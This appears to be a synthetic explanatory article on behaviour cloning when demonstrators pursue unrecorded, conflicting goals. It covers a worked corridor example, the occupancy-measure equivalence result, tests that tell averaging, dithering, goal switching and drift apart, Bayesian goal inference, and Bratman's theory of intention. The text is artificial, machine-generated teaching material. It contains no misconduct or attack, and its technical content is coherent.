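# Goal switching and incoherent intentions in policies that imitate people with conflicting aims

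## Learning to act from people who want different things

Imitation learning methods train machines to act from recordings of people acting. The recordings show what each person did but usually leave out what the person was trying to achieve. Often this does no harm, but it matters when people with different aims pass through the same situation. For example, two recordings from a car's windscreen camera may show almost the same view of a junction, after which one driver turns left and the other turns right. Neither driver made a mistake, because they were going to different places, but their destinations weren't recorded.

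A network that has to predict the steering from the image now has two correct outputs for the same input. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) point out that the mapping from image to control command is then no longer a function. They write the driver's action as a = E(o, h), where o is the camera input and h is the driver's internal state, including intentions, goals and prior knowledge. The learner receives only o. They grant that the leftover variation can be modeled as randomness, but say this misses the cause of the behavior. Even if such a car learned to turn without hitting anything, it would "wander the streets, making arbitrary decisions at intersections".

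### Policies, demonstrations and the cloning objective

A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. The situation can mean the state (s), which is everything about the world that affects what happens next, or an observation (o), which is the part of the state that the sensors capture, such as a single camera frame. In *IntentVLA*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm holding a slice of bread that should go into the skillet at one moment and back to the plate at another, although the camera frames from the two moments look almost identical. They built twelve tasks around ambiguities of this kind and, for frames from the ambiguous stretches, looked up the five most similar frames in the data. On average, 49.7 percent of these neighbors called for a different next move. Because the tasks were designed to be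 ambiguous, the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is in ordinary data, but it shows that a single frame can reveal little about the right next move.

The bread example is ambiguous because information about the world is missing, and earlier frames can supply it by showing where the bread came from or how far the task has got. The junction is harder because even a perfect description of the road, the car and the traffic would omit the destination, which is a fact about the driver. Unless the driver has already signaled or changed lane, nothing outside the driver's head determines which way the car will go.

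A demonstration is a recording of a person acting, as a sequence of observations and actions, and an episode is one such recording from start to finish. The goal (g) is the outcome the demonstrator was acting to bring about. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the demonstrations as an ordinary prediction problem: given the state, predict what the person did. In the form that Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, use, training looks for the policy

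$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where the sum runs over all N recorded pairs of a state and the action that followed. If a policy gave probability 0.9 to what the person in fact did, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. Probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The penalty has no upper limit as the probability goes to zero, so it is very expensive for a policy to rule out something that somebody in the data did.

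The formula has no g, and it describes a Markov policy, one that looks only at the current state. A history-conditioned policy also sees earlier observations or actions, and its objective is the same with the history in place of s. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, gives a general version that includes both a history and a task condition (*Physical AI*, 2026), which is fine as long as the data contain both.

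Morin and colleagues note that with unlimited data and a large enough network, the clone becomes equal to the expert. This assumes there is only one expert. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in the standard survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, observe that many methods make this assumption without stating it, and that anyone with several experts must decide whom to imitate or how to combine them. The question still matters because people still use cloning. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call it a foundational technique for large-scale robot control. They suspect that much of its odd behavior arises because people move along narrow paths, use a variety of strategies, and act on more than the present state.

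### The fork in the road

The problem appeared in one of the first neural networks to steer a vehicle. *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network; Pomerleau, 1988) described a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that drove a converted Chevy van. Its input was a coarse video image and a laser range image, and its output was a row of 45 units, each standing for one curvature, from a sharp left through straight ahead to a sharp right. It was trained to produce a "hill" of activation centered on the curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven meters ahead. On the road, the most active unit set the steering. After training on 1,200 computer-generated road images, the network could follow a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

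At a fork, Pomerleau's driving network could produce two widely different directions at once, one for each branch, and the result was often "an oscillation in the dictated travel direction". Pomerleau did not explain the mechanism, but the design suggests that when the two peaks in the output were nearly equal in height, a slight change in the image could make the other peak taller and switch the steering command to the other branch. The only information the network carried from one image to the next was a single unit indicating whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, so it could not keep track of which branch it had begun to take.

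This version of ALVINN learned from synthetic images, each with one correct curvature, so the conflict at the fork came from a road with two possible centers to follow and not from human drivers who disagreed. The same ambiguity remained when the network learned from people. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau reported that the network could now learn in under five minutes by watching a person drive. It then drove for up to half a mile, until it came to a dead end or a difficult intersection. Pomerleau planned to handle intersections with a separate module that tracked the van's position on a map and decided which way to turn. Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe carried out this plan with hand-written rules in *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance* (1991), and the van could follow a route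 to a chosen destination. The networks still relied on the map for the destination. Codevilla and colleagues quoted the passage about the fork some thirty years after Pomerleau wrote it, and they also supplied the missing choice from outside, as a command to the network.

### Actions inferred from video

A driver has one destination at a time, but recordings of thousands of people contain many different goals. The largest collections of recorded human behavior are videos, which are missing other information.

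Videos of people using a computer show the screen but not the key presses. To fill in the missing actions, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, hired contractors to play the game Minecraft while a program logged their keys and mouse. On this small labeled set they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action taken at a given moment from the frames before and after it. They then used the model to label a far larger set of web videos, and trained a policy to imitate the inferred actions as if they had been recorded.

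Baker and colleagues' best inverse dynamics model learned from 1,962 hours of play, got 90.6 percent of key presses right on contractor recordings it had not seen, and labeled about 70,000 hours of footage. It needed roughly a hundredth of the data that a clone needed for comparable accuracy. They attribute this to the model seeing later frames, so that it only has to work out how the game responds to keys, whereas a clone sees only the past and has to infer what the player intends. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) applies the idea to screen recordings of computer use, recovering clicks, drags, scrolls and typing, and *D2E* (2025) trains one such model to label gameplay across many games.

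The method cannot recover the goal, as a small experiment by Morin and colleagues illustrates. They generated solutions to a ten-by-ten maze in which the target square changed from one episode to the next. An inverse dynamics model that was not given the target reached perfect accuracy, because if the walker has moved one square to the right, the action was "right". A clone that was not given the target could not reach perfect accuracy even after it had seen every possible transition, but a clone that received the target as an input did so with enough data. Actions are harder to read in real footage than in a maze. But the same difference between the two models should hold wherever an action leaves a visible trace and its purpose does not, so labeling more video adds thousands of hours of actions but no information about goals.

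### Notation for a mixture of goals

Three quantities describe a dataset in which people pursue different goals. The first is w_g, the share of episodes whose demonstrator had goal g. These shares sum to one and together make up the goal mixture. If 60 of 100 drives were to the station and 40 were to the hospital, then w_station = 0.6 and w_hospital = 0.4.

Next, d_g(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in an episode with goal g:

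$$d_g(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s \mid g),$$

with T the length of the longest episode. A driver who passes the junction once on the way to the station contributes one visit. A driver who circles the hospital looking for a parking space may pass it three times, and so leaves three examples there in a single episode. Definitions elsewhere often rescale this quantity into a probability. Morin and colleagues divide by the number of steps, and Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey, give later steps less weight. The plain count is more convenient here because cloning weighs every recorded pair equally, and long episodes contain more pairs.

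Last, π_g(a|s) is the probability that a person pursuing g takes action a in state s. At the junction, π_station(left|s) might be close to 1 and π_hospital(left|s) close to 0. We need both d_g and π_g because different behaviors can visit the same states equally often. In an example from Burnwal and colleagues, this happens when one agent runs clockwise around a circle and another runs counterclockwise. The product d_g(s)π_g(a|s) is the occupancy measure, which is how often people with goal g are in s and do a there.

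Two goals conflict at a state if people with each goal reach that state and tend to act differently in it. We can't compute how likely people with each goal are to reach a state, how they act there, or whether their goals conflict directly from the recordings alone, because they don't include people's goals.

### Goals, skill and style

People also differ in skill and style. Neither is the subject here, though both produce data that look much like data from people with different goals.

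When demonstrators differ in skill rather than in goals, there is a single optimal policy to aim for. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) deals with demonstrators of unknown expertise and aims for the policy that earns the most reward, so the learner has to work out whom to trust and when. Burnwal and colleagues describe methods that rank demonstrations from good to bad and learn a reward that explains the ranking. No such ranking exists at the junction, because the driver who turned left for the station was not trying to get to the hospital.

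People with the same goal can pursue it in different ways, and some early work on behavioural cloning dealt with these differences of style by hand. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe an experiment in which three people each flew the same flight plan thirty times in a simulator, which gave about 90,000 recorded events. A pilot can hold an altitude by adjusting the throttle or by making regular small corrections with the elevators, so the experimenters built a separate autopilot for each pilot. They also divided every flight into seven stages (take off, level out, turn and so on), since each stage had its own goal, and a hand-written program decided when to move from one stage to the next. These steps removed differences of style and goal before any learning began, which was possible only because the experimenters had written the flight plan and knew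 every goal in it. Bain and Sammut remark that the clones had no representation of goals and could fail entirely in situations outside their training data.

Without that kind of knowledge, it is hard to tell whether demonstrations vary because people have different goals or because they reach the same goal in different ways. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes both sources of variety, including goals pursued in arbitrary orders. It measures the variety by sorting the recorded states and actions into ten clusters each, then checking how often states in one cluster go with the same cluster of actions. A score of 1 means they always do, and 0.1 means the actions are scattered at random. Demonstrations of rotating an object with a robot hand scored lower than those of pushing or picking up a block with an arm. But the score can't separate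 the two sources, because either would lower it.

The line between goal and style also depends on how the task is described. "Get past the tree" is one goal with two styles, while "get past the tree on the left" and "get past the tree on the right" are two goals. Under either description, a policy that wavers between left and right hits the tree, so some of the tools built for style also apply to goals. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025), for example, treats style as a hidden variable that belongs to a whole trajectory, and distinguishes variety between steps from variety between episodes. That distinction matters at least as much for goals. Lian and colleagues observe that human demonstrators differ across episodes, but each tends to stick to one course within an episode.

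A policy that imitates many people with different goals has no single person's intentions behind it. What does it learn when the goals are missing from the data, and in which states does mixing them do damage? If it fails, how can an observer tell whether it steered between two goals, kept switching goals, or reached states that no demonstrator visited? Can a memory of its recent past keep it on one goal, or does someone have to specify the goal, and what can be done when the recordings don't label goals? What would coherence mean for an agent whose goals come from many people, and is an incoherent agent safer or only harder to predict?

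## What a single policy learns when goals are not recorded

The cloning objective splits into a separate problem for each state. Suppose that of every 100 recorded pairs that begin at state s, 30 show a left turn and 70 a right turn. A policy that gives the turns probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61 per pair, the lowest possible, compared with 0.69 for an even split. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the clone's probabilities at s therefore approach the shares in the data.

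Those shares depend on who passes through s. In an average episode, people with goal g contribute w_g d_g(s) visits to s, and on a fraction π_g(a|s) of those visits they take action a. Adding up the actions over all goals and dividing by the total number of visits gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_g p(g\mid s)\,\pi_g(a\mid s),\qquad p(g\mid s)=\frac{w_g\,d_g(s)}{\sum_{g'} w_{g'}\,d_{g'}(s)}.$$

Here p(g|s) is the probability that a recorded visit to s came from someone with goal g, and it can be far from w_g. If the 60 station drivers from the earlier example each pass the junction once and the 40 hospital drivers each pass it three times, the recordings contain 60 visits by station drivers and 120 by hospital drivers. The clone then acts like a hospital driver at the junction two-thirds of the time, although most of the drives went to the station.

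Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, give the same formula for any recordings that leave out what guided the person, whether that was a goal, an instruction or who the person was. They note that such data mix goals across whole trajectories, since each person keeps one goal from start to finish. The clone instead mixes goals at every action. It behaves exactly as if it drew a goal from p(g|s), took one step as a person with that goal would, and then independently drew another goal at the next state.

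The formula assumes that the network can spread its probability over several actions. A network that outputs a single steering angle fails differently, which the next section covers.

### A corridor with two exits

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with an exit at each end. People start in cell 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, choose an exit by tossing a fair coin, and walk straight to it, one cell per step. The recordings show their positions and steps but not the exits they chose.

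A person heading right passes through cell x if they started at x or to the left of it, so d_right(x) = x/3. In the same way, d_left(x) = (4 − x)/3. Half of the people go each way, so the goal shares cancel:

$$p(\text{right}\mid x)=\frac{x}{x+(4-x)}=\frac{x}{4}.$$

The clone steps right with probability 1/4 in cell 1, 1/2 in cell 2 and 3/4 in cell 3. It is more likely to step toward the nearer exit because most people recorded near an exit are heading for it.

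After the clone's first step, half of the runs have left, and the other half are again spread evenly over the three cells. So half of the remaining runs leave at each later step.

| Steps to leave | Share of people | Share of clone runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average number of steps | 2 | 2 |

The clone's runs differ from people's runs even though the averages are equal. With a deadline of three steps, people always finish and the clone finishes 7 times in 8. People never turn around, but the clone does in 3 runs out of 16. From the middle cell, it steps one way and then comes back with probability 1/4. From cell 1, it leaves at once with probability 3/4 and walks straight to the far exit with probability 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/32, so the other 5/32 of its runs include a reversal. By symmetry, the probability of a reversal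 is the same from cell 3, and the average over the three starting cells is 3/16.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer version of this corridor, with 1,000 cells. The demonstrators always finish before a deadline equal to the corridor's length, and the clone meets it with probability 1 − e⁻², or about 86 percent. This is because in a corridor of length N, a fraction 2/N of the remaining runs leaves at each step, so a fraction (1 − 2/N)^N of all runs is still inside after N steps, which approaches e⁻² as N grows.

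The clone averages over goals with weights p(g|s), which depend on the state. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) defines a "default" policy, what an agent might do if it knew nothing about its goal, by averaging over goals with the same weights in every state. In the corridor, that default would choose left or right with equal probability in every cell. It would take 10/3 steps on average to leave the short corridor and roughly 167,000 to leave one of length 1,000, where the clone needs 500. The clone does better because the state it is in carries evidence about what people there were trying to do.

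### Why the averages agree

The equal averages follow from a general theorem. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that for any policy, including one that has a memory or picks among several policies, there is a Markov policy with the same occupancy measure. The Markov policy's probability of taking action a in state s is the expected number of times the original policy takes a in s, divided by the expected number of times it visits s. A crowd of demonstrators counts as a single policy that draws a goal at the start of each episode and remembers it to the end, and applying the construction to this policy gives the mixture formula.

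The proof is a kind of bookkeeping. Write D(s) for the expected number of visits the crowd makes to s in an episode, p₀(s) for the probability of starting there, and P(s|s′,a) for the probability that action a in state s′ leads to s. Every visit to s is either a start or an arrival from somewhere, so

$$D(s)=p_0(s)+\sum_{s'}\sum_a D(s')\,\pi(a\mid s')\,P(s\mid s',a).$$

This equation describes the crowd, but it can use the clone's probabilities π(a|s′) because the clone takes each action in s′ exactly as often per visit as the crowd does. Where the action leads depends only on s′ and a. The clone's own visits satisfy the same equation. Substituting the equation into itself t times expresses D(s) as the clone's visits to s in its first t steps plus a remainder that shrinks to zero as t grows. The crowd and the clone therefore visit every state equally often.

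In the corridor, each of the three inner cells gets an average of 2/3 of a visit per run. Cell 2, for example, gets 1/3 from runs that start there and 1/6 from each neighbor, because a quarter of the visits to cell 1 and a quarter of the visits to cell 3 lead to cell 2.

Any reward that depends only on the state and action, and adds up over an episode, has an average total equal to the sum of D(s)π(a|s)r(s,a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure, D(s)π(a|s), therefore have the same average total. Time to leave is one such reward, with one unit per step. Others are the fuel a car burns, the number of times it mounts the curb, and the share of runs that end at each exit. Someone who checked a clone only against such averages would find nothing wrong with it.

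The result is older than the paper by Laroche and colleagues, who knew a version of it from unpublished lecture notes and thought nobody had formally proved it. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, had already credited a proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar. That line of work mostly concerns discounted rewards, where a reward counts for less the later it comes, and Feinberg and colleagues warn that the equivalence can fail without discounting. Laroche and colleagues show that the equivalence requires, roughly, that the expected numbers of visits stay finite. Demonstrations meet this condition because recordings end.

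Discounting can also make a clone score slightly higher than the people it imitates. Ordinary cloning matches plain visit counts. To match discounted totals, training would have to give less weight to later state-action pairs. Suppose that leaving the corridor is worth 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two, and so on. People then average 0.813 and the clone averages 0.818, because its many one-step exits raise its average more than its few long runs lower it.

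### What the equal averages leave out

The theorem requires that the policy have access to the whole state, fit the data exactly and start where the demonstrators started, and that the score add up over steps as just described. A task can violate any of these requirements.

Whether a step meets a deadline depends on when it happens, which the cell number does not show. A clone that also received a step counter would match how people are distributed across the cells at each step. In the short corridor it would always finish within three steps, but it would still reverse in one run out of six. A clone in cell 2 at its second step must have come from cell 1 or cell 3, but equal numbers of people in the recordings arrive from each side, so it goes each way with equal probability. Lazzati and colleagues say more generally that a clone with a counter would match how often people are in each state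 and what they do there, but not their trajectories. They add that practitioners seldom give policies a counter.

**New starting states.** If every run starts in the middle cell, the clone from the corridor takes 8/3 steps on average, while people take 2. Let T₁ and T₂ be the clone's average times from cells 1 and 2. From cell 1 it takes a step and then, a quarter of the time, continues from cell 2, so T₁ = 1 + T₂/4. From cell 2 it takes a step and continues from cell 1 or its mirror image, so T₂ = 1 + T₁. This gives T₁ = 5/3 and T₂ = 8/3. People average 2 steps from every cell, so the clone is faster from the end cells and slower from the middle. These differences cancel when runs start evenly across the three cells.

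A clone trained on people who all started in the middle behaves differently. Everyone recorded in cell 1 is heading left and everyone recorded in cell 3 is heading right, so the clone chooses a direction at random once, in cell 2, and then walks straight out. Its runs are indistinguishable from people's. Hidden goals cause problems in the original corridor because people with different goals walk through the same cells for several steps in a row.

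**Hidden facts about the world.** A goal is hidden from the clone but does not affect what an action does. A car that turns left goes left whatever the driver's destination is, and the bookkeeping relies on this. Other facts that the recordings omit can change what an action leads to. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes drivers who respond to car horns in a dataset that contains only images. Suppose that a horn warns of danger on one approach in ten, and that drivers brake only then. The clone will brake just as often, but at random, so on nine approaches in every hundred the horn will sound and the clone will drive on into danger, which no demonstrator ever did.

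A policy with memory may be able to recover some of the missing information. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, 2022) studies cases where the full history eventually reveals what the expert could see, after which the learner can act as the expert would.

The formula divides by the number of visits to s, so it is undefined at states that nobody visited. A clone that fits the data only approximately can make a small error, reach one of these states and act arbitrarily from there. Lazzati and colleagues construct a worst case in which an imitation error of at most ε per step leads to a loss that grows like 2^H × ε over an episode of H steps. The demonstrator in their example is Markov, so this problem arises even without a mixture of goals.

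Suppose the task depends on history, such as leaving by the exit one first stepped toward. All the people succeed, and the clone succeeds in 7 runs out of 8. If the clone instead has to act for a person who wants exit 4, starting in a random inner cell like everyone else, it reaches that exit half of the time. The theorem does not apply here, because a reward for reaching one's own goal depends on the goal as well as the state and action.

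The clone also differs from people in what it does after a given step, which averages over all trips don't show. Everyone who steps from cell 1 to cell 2 goes on to exit 4, but after the same step the clone leaves by exit 0 half of the time. Ghugare and colleagues prove that this can happen however much data there is, using a five-state example in which the clone sometimes goes from state 2 to state 4 and no demonstrator ever does. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, where they explain that the clone visits each state as often as its demonstrators do overall, but what follows a given state and action can be different. Both groups also see a use for this, because a clone that joins the first part of one person's route to the last part of another's can show that a trip nobody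 made is possible, and a policy that knew its goal could then learn to make that trip on purpose.

A clone can match people's average score but differ in the spread of its scores and in how often it succeeds at a task that depends on them. Suppose there are two rooms in a row, each containing a coin. Half of the people pick up both coins and half pick up neither, so they average one coin. The clone picks up each coin independently with probability 1/2. It also averages one coin, but half of its runs end with exactly one, a result that no person had. If the task is to buy something that costs two coins, people succeed half of the time and the clone a quarter of the time.

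In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that a Markov policy cannot always match an expert's distribution of total reward. They give a three-step task, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, in which every Markov policy's distribution is at least 0.5 away from that of an expert who uses history, measured by the area between the cumulative curves. They are concerned with attitudes to risk in areas such as finance and driving, where two people with the same average reward may have very different chances of disaster. A policy that also keeps track of the reward collected so far can match the expert's distribution exactly, but its designers have to know what the reward was.

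The same mechanism applies when the missing information is not a goal. Laroche and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a single state in which an agent can wait or stop. If a person always waits nine times and then stops, one recorded action in ten is a stop, so the clone stops with probability 1/10 at every step. Its runs last ten steps on average, as the person's do, but a tenth of them end at the first step and about an eighth are still going after twenty.

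Lazzati and colleagues found a pause like this in real demonstrations. In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a drawer, the person controlling the arm reached the handle and held still for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, before pulling. The image hardly changed during the pause, so a Markov policy could only give some probability to waiting and some to moving, and its prediction error jumped at that point. When the policy ran the arm, it departed from the demonstrations there and ended up in states missing from its training data, where it performed poorly.

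### Steps that every goal shares

Where people with different goals act the same way, the clone does too. If people in state s take action a with probability 0.95 whatever their goal, the clone also takes it with probability 0.95, because the weights p(g|s) add up to 1. If the probability varies slightly from goal to goal, the clone's probability lies between the lowest and the highest.

In a hypothetical building game, each player wants a boat, a house or a sword, all of which need wood. Every player starts each episode by walking to a tree and chopping it, and the clone does this as reliably as they do. The players' actions then diverge, and the clone's actions scatter among the three projects. This prediction follows from the formula, not from an experiment, and it assumes that the clone has fitted the data well and can see what it is carrying.

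The length of the shared stretch depends on what each goal requires. If a boat takes 5 logs and a house takes 40, boat builders and house builders act alike only up to the fifth log. When the recordings contain equal numbers of each and no one making a sword, a clone with 5 logs starts building a boat half of the time. If it chops a sixth log instead, it reaches a state where the recordings contain only house builders, so it continues to 40. An agent can stay on course without memory when what it observes, such as the log count here, records its progress. A half-built wall is a better record than a position in a corridor, where people with either goal may be standing.

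This also explains why a fork can be harmless. Goyal and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the bottom and the goal is at one end of the crossbar. Everyone walks up the stem. At the junction the clone picks a side at random. Only people whose goal was at that end entered that arm, so the clone walks to the end. In the corridor, by contrast, it has to choose again in every cell.

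Researchers have developed ways to find forks for other purposes. Goyal and colleagues call a state a "decision state" if knowing the goal changes what an agent does there, so in the T only the junction counts. They measure how far the agent's action probabilities given the goal differ from its default probabilities without the goal, and send a new agent to explore the places where the difference is large. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses a similar idea to work out what a human partner wants. The method compares the actions that policies for different candidate goals would take in a state, adds up the disagreements, and labels the state a "critical decision point" if the total passes a threshold. A person's next move there reveals the most about their goal. The actions of a clone that isn't given the goal will vary most in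 the same places. Both methods start from policies for known goals, so neither can find the forks in recordings that leave the goals out.

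## How to tell averaging, dithering, goal switching and drift apart

Many networks output a single number, such as a steering angle, instead of a probability for each action, and learn by minimizing squared error, the square of the difference between the output and what the person did. Suppose that half of the drivers who reach a divider in the road steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). A network that always outputs +1 is right half of the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. A network that always outputs 0 is off by 1 every time, so its average squared error is 1. Training therefore favors 0, and the car drives into the divider. The problem remains when the split is uneven. If 70 percent of the drivers go right, the best output is the average, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, an angle that no driver chose.

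A policy is averaging when it takes an action between those that serve different goals, and that action serves none of them. *Physical AI* gives the example of a cup that some people pick up by the handle and others by the rim, where the average of the two can be an invalid grasp. An observer can test for averaging by comparing the policy's action with what people did in the most similar recorded situations. If the action falls in a gap between two groups of recorded actions, the policy is averaging. An observer can't detect this from the training error, because the averaged action minimizes that error.

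In the corridor, averaging looks like indecision. The average recorded step in cell x is x/4 − (4 − x)/4 = (x − 2)/2, which is half a cell to the left in cell 1, zero in cell 2, and half a cell to the right in cell 3. A network that outputs this average would stay in cell 2 forever, although nobody in the recordings ever stood still.

### Failures of a policy that does choose

A policy that samples one of the recorded actions avoids the divider but may not stick with its choice. Dithering means alternating between incompatible goals with little progress on any. To detect it, an observer can count the reversals in a stretch of behavior and compare the distance the policy covered with its net progress toward a goal. A walker who goes right, left, right, left covers four cells but ends up no closer to any goal.

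In a goal switch, the policy drops an unfinished goal and takes up another, which it may then pursue steadily. The evidence for a switch is that the goal that best explains the behavior changes during a run while the old goal is still unfinished. About 10 percent of the corridor clone's runs switch, reversing exactly once and then going straight to an exit, and about 9 percent dither, reversing at least twice. The same rule produces both behaviors, which differ only in how often the policy changes direction and how far it gets between changes.

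Switches are easy to count in a task with visibly different routes. In *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated task with several routes around a set of obstacles. Their policy planned several actions at a time and replanned during the run. They defined the Mode Switch Rate as the share of classifiable pairs of consecutive plans that changed route within the same obstacle stage. Moving on to the next stage did not count as a switch. A standard policy switched in 3.97 percent of pairs. At that rate, if a run contained 20 such pairs and the switches were independent, more than half of all runs would include at least one switch.

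Drift is the gradual loss of the original goal, with no single step at which the behavior changes. A player who sets out to gather wood for a house might walk to a slightly more distant tree each time and end up exploring a far-off forest. If an observer measures progress toward the original goal over successive stretches of the run, a goal switch shows up as a sudden drop in progress and drift as a slow decline. Checking only whether each movement follows smoothly from the last can miss the change, and Wu and colleagues warn that even a switch of route need not produce a large error at any one step. Drift also differs from the buildup of small errors that carries a car off the road. If that car continued to the station after someone put it back on the road, it would have kept its goal.

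A policy idles when it copies people's pauses but not whatever ended them, as a Markov policy may do when it learns from the person who paused at the drawer handle. One can test for idling by comparing the clone's pauses with people's pauses in the same situation, looking at the lengths of individual pauses and not only the averages. A clone that stands still where nobody paused is not idling, but it may be averaging, like the network in the middle of the corridor.

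A policy can pass all of these tests by pursuing only one of the goals in its data. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) checks for lost variety by sorting completed runs by what the policy did in them and computing the entropy of the result,

$$H=-\sum_m \hat p(m)\log_2 \hat p(m),$$

where p̂(m) is the share of runs that ended in behavior m. Two equally common outcomes give 1 bit and a single outcome gives 0. The corridor clone and the people it imitates both score 1 bit, since half of the runs end at each exit, so entropy can show that a goal has disappeared but not that the policy switched goals along the way. *Physical AI* recommends measuring both success with each strategy and consistency.

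### Inferring a goal from a path

The tests for switching and drift require an observer to infer which goal a stretch of behavior served, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do this with Bayes' rule. They list the possible goals and compute the best action for each goal at each position. They assume that an agent errs with probability ε and otherwise takes a best action. For each goal, they multiply the probabilities of all the steps to measure how well that goal explains the path.

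People change goals partway through, so Orseau and colleagues add a switching prior, borrowed from work on data compression. Under this prior, the agent switches to a different goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Suppose someone in the corridor starts in cell 2 and goes right, left, left, left, and 10 percent of steps are errors. The person may have wanted the left exit all along and made one mistake, or wanted the right exit and changed their mind after the first step.

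| Explanation | Prior probability of this pattern | Probability of the four steps | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit throughout | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729 | 0.018 |
| Right exit, then left after one step | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 0.164 |

A single switch after the first step is 9 times as likely as steady pursuit of the left exit. The two explanations have equal prior probability, because the chance of switching after the first step is 1/2, the same as the chance of staying. They differ only in the probability they give the first step, which is 0.9 under the switch and 0.1 under steady pursuit. When all possible sequences of goals are included, the single early switch gets about 80 percent of the probability and steady pursuit about 9 percent.

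This result depends heavily on the prior. The update formula printed by Orseau and colleagues draws the new goal from all the goals, including the current one, so with two goals half of the "switches" change nothing and the ratio falls to 3 to 1. If people switched with a constant probability of 5 percent per step, the ratio would be 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47, and one mistaken step would be the better explanation by about 2 to 1. The 1/(t + 1) rule also makes switches rarer over time. This gives about four in the first 100 steps and about two in the next 900, so the rule would suit a short path better than a long recording of a player who stays equally easy to distract.

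Orseau and colleagues asked when it makes sense to call something an agent. They compared explanations that give a system goals with explanations that treat it as a "device", which reacts by fixed rules to the cell in front of it and its last action. In one of their grid-world paths, the system heads for one balloon and turns toward another before reaching it. They scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the path, so lower is better. The device scored 64.5, an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3. An observer who didn't allow for switches would have called the system a device. Orseau and colleagues conclude that something can switch goals and still count as an agent, as long as the switches are rare.

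A good fit does not prove that there was a goal. The corridor clone produces right, left, left, left with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/4, or about 0.047. A model of a person who changes goals and makes errors 10 percent of the time gives the same path a probability of about 0.10, summed over all sequences of goals. An observer who saw only this run would therefore favor, by about 2 to 1, the explanation that a person changed goals, even if the clone had produced it. The clone's own rule fits better only over many runs, when its frequencies become visible.

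The rate of switching can also be learned from the recordings. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, assume that each person has a hidden intent that can change during the task. Their method learns a policy that depends on the state and the intent, and a rule for how the intent changes given the state and the previous intent. Starting from a rough model, it repeatedly finds the most likely sequence of intents for each recording and updates the policy and the rule to fit. Different models of intent can produce the same frequencies of states and actions, so Seo and Unhelkar also match how often each intent occurs and follows another. Someone must specify the possible intents beforehand, and the method can use intent labels for some of the recordings if they exist.

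### Intention and commitment

Dropping a goal is sometimes right, so the tests need a standard for when a policy should have kept it. The usual starting point is the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention, set out in a 1987 book and summarized in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). In this theory, someone who intends to fly home on Sunday, and doesn't just strongly want to, treats the question as settled, plans the taxi around the flight, and rules out an afternoon engagement that would clash with it. They normally won't reopen the question without a relevant change in what they believe or want. Bratman argues that people have reason to form intentions because thinking takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

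Someone who comes to believe they can't do what they intended still has to reconsider. Other changes, such as arriving at a theater to find the tickets cost more than expected, make reconsidering an option but don't require it. Reconsidering might lead to a better evening, but the improvement may not be worth the effort of working it out and rearranging everything else. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have dropped after reconsidering it.

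Cohen and Levesque turned part of this theory into logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). According to the 1994 web summary *Cohen and Levesque*, their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent with a persistent goal believes it has not yet reached the goal, and keeps the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or never will. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), Rao and Georgeff (1991) define three kinds of agent by when they may drop an intention.

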